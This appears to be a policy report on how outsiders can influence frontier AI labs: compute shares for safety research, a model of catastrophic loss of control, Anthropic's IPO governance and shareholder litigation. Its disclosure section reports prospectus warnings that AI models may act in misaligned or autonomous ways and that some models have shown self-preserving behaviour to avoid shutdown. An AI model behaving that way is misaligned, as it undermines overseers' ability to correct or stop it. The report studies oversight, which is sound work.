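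None of these steps determines the share that goes to safety, though. The contracts set how much compute Anthropic must pay for, but Anthropic decides how to use it. According to Tom's Hardware, the company pools all its compute across every kind of work, so chips bought for one purpose can serve another. Next week, it could double the share of research compute that goes to safety without breaking a contract.

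The cost of doing so depends on where the compute comes from. Doubling the 6% would have taken roughly another $360 million of compute in the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion in that period and brought in $16.3 billion, or almost $7 for every dollar spent. Taking the $360 million from customers would have removed 15% of their capacity and, at the average rate, $2.4 billion of sales. The real loss would probably have been smaller, because Anthropic could have turned away its least valuable customers first. Taking the compute from capability research would not have reduced sales at first, but it would have delayed the next model.

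Fixed compute bills make it more expensive for Anthropic to move compute from customers to safety research while demand is strong. If demand collapsed, the effect would reverse, since Anthropic would be paying for idle chips and could give them to safety researchers at almost no extra cost, though it might also be laying off those researchers.

The broad division of compute has so far remained flexible, with Anthropic and OpenAI both changing it a great deal in about a year while signing very large contracts. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. The estimates for OpenAI moved the other way, with research's share falling from three quarters to half. It is impossible to tell from one week's measurement whether the safety share is equally flexible.

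Growth also gives outsiders a chance to push for more safety spending, because a company adding computing capacity can raise the share that goes to safety without taking chips from any team that already has them. The largest increases in Anthropic's capacity are still to come, so, judging by its contracts alone, it may not be too late to campaign for a larger share.

### Why early safety work may protect more

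Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled what moving compute into safety research might achieve. The model follows one company through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

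The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. In simplified notation, the danger in any month is:

danger = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

State risk is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for a month. Step risk is the danger of training a stronger model, regardless of how long the training takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves all later risk.

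The speed at which knowledge grows depends on the safety share s:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

Half of what a company learns about safety comes from watching the models it already runs, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so almost tripling safety's share of compute, from 5% to 14.8%, makes learning only 36% faster. This still matters because the gains accumulate. After 18 months at a 5% share, safety knowledge has cut the monthly danger to about 21% of what it would be without that knowledge, compared with about 12% at a 14.8% share.

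The chance of catastrophe over the whole period falls from 75% to 58%. The compute for this comes from serving customers, whose share drops from 45% to 35%. Capability research still gets half of all compute, so every new model arrives on schedule.

Using the safety compute earlier cuts the risk to 51% for the same total loss to customers. In this version, more than a third of all compute goes to safety at the start, and the share falls in steps until it is back at 5% when capability is halfway to the endpoint. A simpler rule cuts the risk to 52%. The company keeps 25.8% of compute in safety until capability is 30% of the way to the endpoint, then goes straight back to 5%.

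Early safety spending works in the model because most of the danger comes late. Progress speeds up so much that capability reaches the halfway point only around month 15, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Safety knowledge gained in month 2 therefore reduces nearly all of the danger, rather than only what is left by month 17. Early safety work also takes less away from customers, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to withhold from them. "Early" here means about the first 12 of the 18 months, when the simple rule keeps safety spending high.

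### How far to trust the numbers

These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, and Gan does not present them as estimates of the real risk. The 75% starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the same front-loaded spending lowers it to 14%. Gan also took from that example the judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and set the productivity of safety research to match, which makes the research quite effective. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts, perhaps because an AI still under control can help align its successors.

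The advice to spend early depends most on how the productivity of safety research changes over time. In Gan's baseline, capability research becomes ten times as productive by the end of the period because better models help with it, while safety research gets no such boost. Someone who expects AI to speed up both could reasonably prefer to save compute for later, when each chip would contribute more to safety. So could someone who thinks the important failures appear only in stronger models.

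Gan calculates that if safety researchers' productivity rises steadily with AI capability, it would have to more than triple over the period for the advice to spend early to reverse at any point. Even that may not be enough, because waiting leaves more of the danger unaddressed. A tenfold rise, the same as for capability research, would exceed that minimum. The case for early safety spending is therefore fairly robust if AI helps safety researchers modestly, but much less so if it helps them as much as it helps capability researchers.

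For outsiders, the model's biggest simplification is that the company has no aims of its own and a regulator can see how it uses compute and enforce any division between safety and capabilities. The model can therefore help outsiders decide what to ask for, but not judge whether they could get it.

### Who should give up the compute

The 58% and 51% results are for safety compute taken from customers, but it could also come from capability research. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level but also leaves people exposed to each level for longer. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm of longer exposure, and a unit of safety compute taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers.

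Slowing research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that research no longer needs once the frontier is finished. If customers could use all of that compute, they would end up with 95% of the total, and delaying this would hurt them so much that it would be better to take safety compute from customers than from research. If they could use none of it, delay would hurt them little, and some safety compute should come from capability research too. The better choice changes when customers' final share of compute is about 63.5%.

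Company accounts matter because losing one percentage point of compute barely slows capability research that already has a large share. Gan finds that once capability research takes more than 64% of all compute, extra safety compute should come from it rather than from serving customers, however much compute customers could use later. The prospectus implies that at least 62% of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes from the later figure that extra safety compute should come from capability research, though spending on things other than paying customers is a broad enough category that the true research share could be below 64%.

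Tom's Hardware's estimates put Anthropic close to the line. Excluding free users leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use. Safety research probably accounts for about 4 points of that, which would leave 62% for capability research and internal use together. Because the 66% is a minimum, Anthropic could be on either side of the line. A regulator could tell who should pay only if the company reported free use, internal use and safety research separately. OpenAI, with about half its compute in research in 2025, was probably below the line, so its answer depends on what customers could use at the end.

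The answer also depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. Gan assumes an exponent of 0.5, which means that halving research compute cuts the pace of progress by 29%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model with an exponent of 0.45, which gives a 27% cut. The difference doesn't affect Gan's conclusions, which change only if the exponent is below 0.31 or above 0.85. Tadepalli also argues that, after accounting for the extra research compute Anthropic had reason to buy, AI's help explains less than half of the company's recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. If that is right, limits on research compute would slow development more than METR's figure suggests.

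### Minimum shares and relabelling

The AI Futures Project has proposed setting minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. The proposal would also limit which models a company may use for research and cap monthly risk. The minimum for customers would counter the temptation to keep the best models for internal use.

A minimum safety share has an effect only if it exceeds what companies already spend. A floor of 5% of research compute would have required no increase from Anthropic in July, while a floor of a third would have required a fivefold increase. In Gan's model, safety spending should start high and fall. Governments often phase in new requirements to give companies time to adjust, but a floor that started low and rose over the takeoff period would require the most safety compute when it protects least.

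Regulators may not need to wait for better knowledge of how safety research works. Gan tested rules that keep the same spending shares throughout, under 13 sets of assumptions about how that research works. In the ten where safety work did not also advance capabilities, a rule chosen in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the best one chosen with full knowledge. However, the comparison did not include front-loaded rules, which do better than fixed ones.

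Fixed rules did much worse in the other three cases, where safety research also sped up capabilities. If customers could use all the freed compute at the end, the worst gap was 5.9 points. Knowing in advance whether these spillovers existed would have closed that gap, but knowing how productive safety research was would not have helped. Outsiders who can study only one of these questions should probably study spillovers.

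Spillovers also make any minimum share easy to evade. A company that must use 20% of its compute for safety can label a project to make its models more reliable as safety work, without changing what it does. It could also meet the target by running large safety experiments that nobody needs. Cloud providers could help check whether their customers comply, since they can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but they could not tell from this whether a training run was for safety.

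*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system of audited disclosure. A company would log every job on its chips, with the person responsible, the type of chip, and the code and data or the model involved. AI tools and staff would then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects classed as not advancing capabilities, and an outside auditor would check them. Any job with a positive effect on capabilities would count as capability work, even if it also improved safety. This rule is stricter than the one Anthropic used for its July measurement, so applying it to the same week's work could produce a figure below 6%.

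Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method by moving work to chips outside the scheme or by misclassifying it. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to check a drastic slowdown, such as their hypothetical cut in capability research from 66% of compute to 20%. It would be much less useful for checking the share of compute spent on safety, because if the 6% refers to all compute, the error could exceed Anthropic's entire safety compute.

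In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else, and they ignore activities that use little compute. The simplest rule they consider counts everything a company does as capability work. Companies could not evade this rule by relabelling their work, but they would have no reason to protect safety research when they had to cut back. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some narrowly defined safety work, but accept that regulators might have to drop the exemption if it proved too hard to judge.

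Both proposals are better suited to capping capability research than to guaranteeing safety research. A strict definition of safety research errs towards slowing development under a cap, but under a minimum safety share it may exclude some of the most useful safety work, because techniques that make models easier to control often make them more useful as well. A cap would also free compute for safety without requiring anyone to decide which projects count as safety research, though the company could use all of that compute to serve customers instead.

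The think tank IFP suggests a conditional version, in which governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and at what level. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move resources either to safety and society's resilience or to wider use of existing AI. Companies would lose nothing until the danger appeared, which should make the plan easier to agree on now. But if Gan is right that the most valuable safety work comes before the most dangerous months, the shift may start too late.

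Disclosure could begin before anyone settles on a cap or a floor. Dean and Larsen would first have large developers report the spending figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires them to publish, then move the figures to documents that carry real legal liability, such as financial reports. Anthropic has filed public accounts since October, so its board and chief executive would have strong reasons to make sure that any safety share reported in them was accurate.

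## Who gets control when an AI company goes public

While a company is private, its founders, directors and early investors can change the rules for who controls it whenever enough of them agree. When it goes public, it usually adopts a new charter that sets how many votes each kind of share carries, who elects the directors and what it takes to amend the charter. In *Description of Capital Stock*, a model prospectus text from the law firm Cooley, the new charter takes effect when the offering is complete. After that, changing the rules requires enough votes as allocated by the new charter.

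Outsiders therefore seem to have a window for influence in the months before a listing. How much influence they have depends on whether they can see the draft and whether the company needs their consent.

### From confidential draft to first day of trading

A US company can start the process of going public by confidentially sending a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the national securities regulator. Anthropic did so on June 1, 2026, and announced only that it had the option to go public after the SEC's review and had not yet set a price or number of shares (Anthropic, 2026). A company can withdraw such a filing at any time, and according to Fortune (2026), the public sometimes never hears about it.

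At this stage, lawyers draft the share classes, and almost no outsiders can read them. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, from the investor site AllMind, reported in early September that no public document yet contained the founders' voting terms. The people best placed to press for changes were those already involved, such as existing shareholders, the banks and Anthropic's largest partners.

SEC staff read the draft and send back comments. They check whether it gives investors the facts they need, not whether the control structure is a good one. The SEC can make a company explain a founders' veto but has no general power to remove it. Its comments can still delay a listing. PitchBook (2026) estimated that comments on unclear governance terms could add 60 to 90 days to Anthropic's. An outsider can write to the SEC about a likely gap in the disclosure, but has to guess what the draft contains.

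Existing shareholders had a more direct say. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic was asking them in late September to approve the founders' control of most votes. This gave them a real chance to object a month before the public filing. But a shareholder who held out for different terms might have had to wait longer to sell its own stock, and Anthropic didn't much need any one investor's money.

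Large investors also get an early look. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reported that Anthropic was already meeting prospective buyers in mid-October. Everyone else had to wait for the public prospectus, which a company must file at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it pitches its shares to investors. Anthropic's drafts were confidential for 147 days before it filed publicly on October 26, and its shares began trading 24 days after that filing. The public could therefore read the terms for about a seventh of the process.

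The last chance to press for changes comes when the banks collect orders and the company sets a price. Investors can offer less for shares with weak voting rights, or refuse to buy, but this works only if the company needs their orders. Demand was very strong when Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. Some of the largest buyers cannot refuse, because they run index funds that hold whatever is in the index. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that most institutional investors would spread their money across the big AI companies in similar ways rather than pick a winner.

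### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic divided ownership and control among five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, adding up to 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters; usually becomes Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer | Yes |
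| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' share at Anthropic, called Class F, always carries slightly more votes than all the Class A shares combined, so issuing new stock does not dilute it. Founders of technology companies usually get shares with a fixed number of extra votes, which new stock can dilute. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of those 10 carries ten votes while the other 90 carry one. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%. If the company later issues another 100 ordinary shares, the founder's portion drops to 34% and the founder loses majority control.

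The 50.1% also doesn't shrink when the founders' own holdings do. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for about $280 million and kept about 3.2% of Class A, according to Financial Express. Together they have around 22% of that class. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave them with 4% or 5%, but the Class F share would still decide every general vote.

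People who bought shares in the offering got very little voting power. They paid $91.6 billion for about 1.1 billion shares. The founders' percentages imply that there are roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares in total, so the new buyers hold about 15% of the class and 7% of general votes. The founders hold about 61% of general votes, counting their personal stock.

Founder LLC votes by majority, so any four of the seven co-founders can direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Four of them could therefore outvote the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president. Control could also narrow as people leave. A founder can lose their place by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the special vote starts to lapse only when two or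 fewer founders "or their successors" remain, so two people would control the vote if three members were left.

Once founder control ends, the board splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. This change may come too late to affect who governs Anthropic when transformative AI arrives. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, expects founder control to outlast the arrival of the systems Anthropic is trying to build.

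### What the trust can do, and who can overrule it

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The directors decide how to strike that balance and can legally put safety ahead of profit, so it matters a great deal who chooses them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic set it up in 2023 as a "purpose trust", whose trustees serve a goal rather than a group of beneficiaries. It has places for five trustees, who may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it would start by choosing one of five directors and gain a majority as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust also gets advance notice of certain major board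 decisions. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that trust-appointed directors first became a majority in April 2026, less than two months before the confidential filing.

The trust now elects four of seven directors. The founders have enough votes to decide the other three seats, two of which belong to Dario and Daniela Amodei, so public shareholders cannot fill any seat on their own. The trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so they would have to elect directors willing to do it. Because the trust's appointees have a majority of only one, a single appointee who sided with the founders could block the dismissal.

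Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations.

The trust's strength depends on how hard its powers are to change. Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that profit-minded stockholders might easily assemble the supermajority needed to overrule the trustees, and that the threat alone could deter the trustees from opposing them. The same critic later obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported the voting thresholds for changing the trust but found that the earlier concerns all stood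 in some form. In June 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a similar warning from Harvard Law.

On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the listing moved the power to overrule the trust to the founders and employees acting together. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If the founders and the trust disagreed, the employees would probably decide the outcome.

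In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the formal right to do. Staff, investors and Microsoft, the company's main backer, pushed back, and Altman returned within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's investors and customers spent that weekend asking its general counsel whether the same could happen there, and that he told them it could not.

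If Anthropic's employees behaved as OpenAI's did, they would back the founders, and they could do so with formal votes as well as the threats to leave that OpenAI's staff used. But they might not, because stock pledged to charity won't make its owner rich and some staff joined for the company's safety mission. The trust is therefore a useful check on founders who have lost their staff's confidence, but a weak one otherwise.

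Thezvi also worries that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and its members include the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. Such people may be excellent at spotting a badly run company, but deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train is a different skill. For that, they would need advice from people who don't depend on Anthropic.

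### Whether any outsider changed the structure

There is no public evidence that one did. In August, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the company wanted to protect its founders from outside shareholder pressure. By late September the press had the main terms, including the 50.1% and the rule that at least three founders must remain. The public prospectus still included those terms a month later.

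Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's pension funds as comptroller, made the most prominent attempt to intervene. In a mid-October letter, he urged Anthropic to delay its listing until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. By early November he had repeated the warning, this time emphasizing shareholders' rights, as Al Bayan reported in *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»*. Anthropic listed about five weeks after the letter.

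Levine had almost nothing that Anthropic needed. The city's funds manage about $330 billion, but only $7 million of that was exposed to Anthropic, less than 0.01% of what the offering raised. The city also could not credibly threaten to avoid the shares after the offering, because its funds track the Russell 3000 index. A spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the index, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*.

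The November date is weak evidence that Levine's letter delayed Anthropic's listing, which earlier reports had placed in October. Reuters had reported in September, weeks before the letter, that the company might wait until after the US midterm elections.

Changes made in private are harder to rule out. The SEC saw the first draft and five amendments before the public saw anything, and investors may have bargained over terms that never leaked. Earlier drafts may have given the founders broader control or the trust less power. Anyone claiming that private influence changed the terms would need to produce an earlier draft.

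Index providers may have more leverage over share classes than a city comptroller does. In 2019 the investment firm Carlyle announced that it would drop its unequal share classes after a prominent index provider decided to keep new companies with such shares out of its main indices. CII Research and Education Fund's *Misalignment Under the Radar* mentions the case but warns that attention to unequal share classes may lead insiders to seek the same control by less visible means. Carlyle was already listed, so a control structure can still change after a listing. But the index provider has since reversed its rule, so Anthropic did not face the same threat.

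### The case for keeping investors out

Anthropic argues that its decisions may affect people far beyond the company, and that directors need enough independence to weigh those people's interests against shareholders'. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust is meant for such "key junctures". The prospectus warns investors that the company may act against their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests.

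It also gives examples of revenue the company has passed up. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety. The second example is weaker evidence than the first, because a company short of chips might drop image generation for purely commercial reasons.

Many large investors object on principle to separating votes from ownership. The usual complaint is that protected insiders stop answering to the people whose money they are spending. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association whose members include big US pension funds, says in *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock* that every share of common stock should have one vote. Its policy also opposes other devices that separate votes from ownership, and it wants boards to keep their power to oversee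 management. Anthropic's structure breaks the one-vote rule in several ways.

Meta is the more worrying precedent for safety. For years, its management resisted shareholder activists who wanted more caution on child safety, and Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes let the company ignore them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle such concerns.

Investors are still unreliable allies for campaigners. Most buy shares to make money, and those like Levine are outnumbered by those who would like the next model sooner. Shielding Anthropic from investors probably makes it safer as long as the founders are more cautious than the market. But if the founders change their minds or are wrong about a risk, that protection also stops shareholders from correcting them. This is a practical concern because Anthropic plans to have AI improve itself, and competitive pressure affects founders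 as well as investors.

### Which windows are still open

The window for influencing who controls SpaceX, which owns xAI, closed when the company listed in June 2026 with unequal share classes that concentrate power in its chief executive, Elon Musk. Campaigners who object to how xAI handles safety have to persuade Musk, or find a regulator, customer or court that can compel him. At Anthropic, they can at least try to persuade four of the seven founders, or the trustees.

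Anthropic's window closed on November 19, when trading began under the new structure. The remaining opportunities mostly concern who fills key roles. The trustees can replace directors, employees can vote on limited matters, and when Anthropic filed, one of the three seats that the founders control had no named occupant. Outsiders can argue publicly for a director or trustee who understands AI safety, but they have no vote that would force the company to appoint one. Public shareholders gain some legal rights and a chance to put proposals to a vote, though the founders can defeat these proposals.

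Outsiders still have time to influence OpenAI before it goes public, since the company does not plan to list until 2027. Altman said in September 2026 that safety concerns made it ill-advised to list that year. Safety may not be the only reason. OpenAI was reportedly missing its revenue targets, and Fortune mentioned speculation that an earlier Anthropic listing could reduce demand for shares in OpenAI, which is less profitable. But because Altman publicly tied the timing to safety, outsiders can fairly ask what has improved on safety when OpenAI does decide to list.

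It would be a mistake for outsiders to wait for OpenAI's public prospectus. OpenAI submitted its confidential draft in June, and if it follows Anthropic's timetable, the terms will be public for about three and a half weeks before they take effect. Outsiders would do better to focus on those whose consent OpenAI needs before then, including its large existing shareholders and the state attorneys general, whose agreement with the company already limits what it can do with its structure. Index providers could also announce in advance which voting arrangements they will accept.

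Their demands need to be specific enough to write into a charter. The charter could end the special votes of founders or a controlling body on a fixed date, even if most of them are still there. It could also require the consent of someone outside the company for any change to a safety body's powers. OpenAI could publish the governance terms months before the rest of the prospectus. This would reveal no financial secrets and would let people other than its shareholders and bankers object while the lawyers can still change the text.

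## What public shareholders can do after the listing

Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, who hold 50.1% of general votes through a special share. But a listing gives shareholders some rights that don't depend on winning a vote. They can read what the company has to publish, sue over misleading statements or neglect of its public purpose, and put proposals before the annual meeting. These options take anywhere from a few days, for some disclosures, to more than five years, for some lawsuits.

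### What a listed company has to publish

US rules have long required listed companies to publish accounts within 40 to 45 days of the end of each quarter, and audited accounts once a year. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) classes the company as a "non-accelerated filer", which gives it 90 days after the end of its financial year to publish the audited accounts, so the first set should be due at the end of March 2027. In September 2025 President Trump called for half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones, which would make shareholders wait longer between reports.

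Companies must announce some events within four business days, including a director's departure or a cyberattack that they judge important to investors. The required events don't include a model deceiving its testers or a safety team losing half its staff. A company must disclose these only if they bear on something else it has to report, or if omitting them would make another of its statements misleading.

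The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, which warn investors what could go wrong, run to about 94 pages. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes a warning that Anthropic's models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Anthropic also reports that some models have shown self-preserving behaviour to avoid being shut down. According to Hindustan Times, the company cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomy can lead to, so it presents at least part of the problem as real.

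An investor can learn from these warnings that loss of control is possible, but not how likely Anthropic thinks it is or what test result would make the company stop training a model. Thezvi found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem.

Anthropic's prospectus is much more specific about lawsuits, where disclosure rules are old and detailed, than about the company's disagreements over whether a model was safe to release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports from the prospectus that the company had recorded $1.2 billion in liabilities for one copyright settlement by June 30, and that four copyright cases were under way in Canada.

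Regulators can make disclosures more precise when they have a standard to apply. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that revenue per employee, at first based on a projection from recent sales, was later based on the past twelve months. The article, written by a deal lawyer, attributes such edits to SEC staff, though their comment letters were not yet public. The SEC has decades of experience checking revenue figures but no comparable experience checking claims about alignment. The drafts also show that Anthropic added the founders' special share during the review, which increased the founders' control, whatever investors asked for in private.

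As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic owes its stockholders a separate statement on how it has promoted its public purpose. Under the Delaware Code, it has to send this only once every two years, and it does not have to publish it or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it. Campaigners could ask Anthropic to promise a yearly public statement with outside certification, a small concession that would need no change in the law.

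Listing will probably also lead developers to disclose information that no rule requires. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press (via Boston 25 News) that public companies answer many more questions because they want investors to trust them. Analysts can ask about safety on an earnings call three months after the listing, but they may not, since they are paid to forecast profits.

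### Suing when the price falls

If a company misleads investors about something that matters to them and its share price falls when the truth comes out, people who bought at the inflated price can sue for their losses. Under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, they must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that the revelation caused the price to fall.

Marta Khomyn, a finance lecturer writing in Asia Times, gives the example of hackers using leaked Claude code to break into US government systems. If Anthropic's shares fell as a result, she argues, investors could sue the company for not disclosing the risk of a leak. But the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b). Investors would have to point to something Anthropic said about its security that the omission made misleading.

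Ninety-four pages of warnings make it harder for shareholders to win a lawsuit, because the company can answer that it told investors about the danger. That defence is weaker if the company described a problem as possible when it had already happened. In March 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data on its social network Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw in October, the shares fell, and investors sued. A trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 2021. Alphabet settled in February 2024, more than five years after the news broke, for $350 million, or about ten hours of revenue at its 2023 rate.

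Some payments are larger. Khomyn notes that Bank of America paid $2.43 billion over its purchase of Merrill Lynch. Labaton, a law firm that sues companies for investors, says in *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* that class actions returned $3.7 billion to investors in 2024, compared with $345 million from SEC enforcement. A class action can recover losses for everyone in the same position through one suit, so an investor who lost $2,000 doesn't have to pay a lawyer $200,000 to sue alone.

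Investors who bought in the offering have a second route if the prospectus was misleading. They do not need to prove that Anthropic intended to deceive anyone, but they can recover only losses below the offering price, and they must sue by November 2029, three years after the offering. Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reports that the shares rose 17% on their first day and fell 8.5% on the second as investors sold AI stocks generally. At about $89, the shares were still above the $83 offering price, so those buyers could have recovered nothing at that point.

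The second day also shows how hard it can be to prove what moved a price. If news of a safety failure had broken that Friday, the two sides could have argued for years over how much of the 8.5% move it caused.

The main limit of securities suits for AI safety is that they compensate investors for a fall in the share price. Suppose a developer quietly halves the testing of a new model and releases it two months early. If sales and the share price rise, investors have no loss to claim, even if the model helps thousands of fraudsters. Khomyn accepts that slow and diffuse harms may never show up clearly in an earnings report. A catastrophe that killed most people, meanwhile, would also end the courts that hear these cases. Securities suits work best for failures between these extremes, such as a concealed break-in or a faked evaluation, that are bad enough to lower the share price but small enough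 for the company to survive.

### How SpaceX limits lawsuits

SpaceX, which owns xAI, has made it much harder for its shareholders to sue. The SEC had long discouraged companies from going public if their rules required shareholders to take disputes to private arbitration. It dropped that objection on September 17, 2025, according to the National Law Review. SpaceX was the first major company to make use of the change.

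Under SpaceX's bylaws, shareholders must first take nearly every dispute to the Texas Business Court, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). If a court issues a final ruling that a claim can't be heard there, the claim goes to binding arbitration. Shareholders give up jury trials and class actions wherever the case is heard.

The order of these steps matters because federal law lets only federal courts hear claims under Rule 10b-5. In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), the law professor Mohsen Manesh explains that SpaceX therefore sends the most important fraud claims to arbitration without saying so directly. The arbitration has most features of a federal trial, including written reasons and a right of appeal, but does not allow class actions. If shareholders file more than three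 similar claims within three years, all but the first have to wait, and the first result does not bind the others.

SpaceX also requires shareholders to own at least 3% of its shares to bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf. That stake is worth about $53 billion at the $1.77 trillion valuation set for the offering. Fortune (2026) used a lower valuation from before the listing, put the figure at $45 billion or more, and concluded that Elon Musk was probably the only person who could bring such a suit. Musk is also the person shareholders would be most likely to sue.

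Courts have not yet decided whether all of these restrictions on lawsuits are enforceable. The ban on class actions looks weakest where no arbitration clause supports it. Until someone successfully challenges the restrictions, which could take years, a lawsuit is a poor means of influencing xAI. Large pension funds objected before the listing. The Texas Lawbook describes a May 13 letter in which New York's state and city comptrollers and the California pension fund CalPERS listed mandatory arbitration among six concerns. SpaceX listed a month later with the clause in place.

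Anthropic's shareholders are in a better position because the company is incorporated in Delaware, which bars companies from forcing shareholders to arbitrate internal corporate claims, such as a suit against directors for neglecting their duties. Federal arbitration law might override that ban, but no company has yet tested this. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Supreme Court Approves Forum Selection Provisions In Corporate Charters* explains that Delaware companies can still require investors to bring claims over a prospectus in federal court, which tends to favour defendants but keeps class actions available.

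The New York State pension fund urged Anthropic and OpenAI to stay in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026). Anthropic stayed, but it may never have considered leaving, so this is weak evidence that the fund had any leverage.

### Suing to enforce the public benefit

Some investors have tried to hold directors responsible for harms outside the company. James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, sued Meta's directors on the theory that most investors own shares in many companies across the economy, so a company that profits by damaging the rest of the economy makes them poorer. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2024 because directors of an ordinary company owe their duty to shareholders as investors in that company.

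Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' returns with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and with its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Only stockholders with a minimum holding, not the affected people, can sue to enforce this duty.

Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023) gives the threshold as 2% of the company's shares or, for a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At $83 a share:

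$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

Before the listing, shareholders needed 2% of Anthropic to bring a suit, a stake worth $19.3 billion when investors valued the company at about $965 billion in May 2026. The listing lowered the requirement to $2 million in stock. Shareholders can combine their holdings, so a hundred people with $20,000 each would qualify. New York City's pension funds should easily qualify once their index funds buy the stock.

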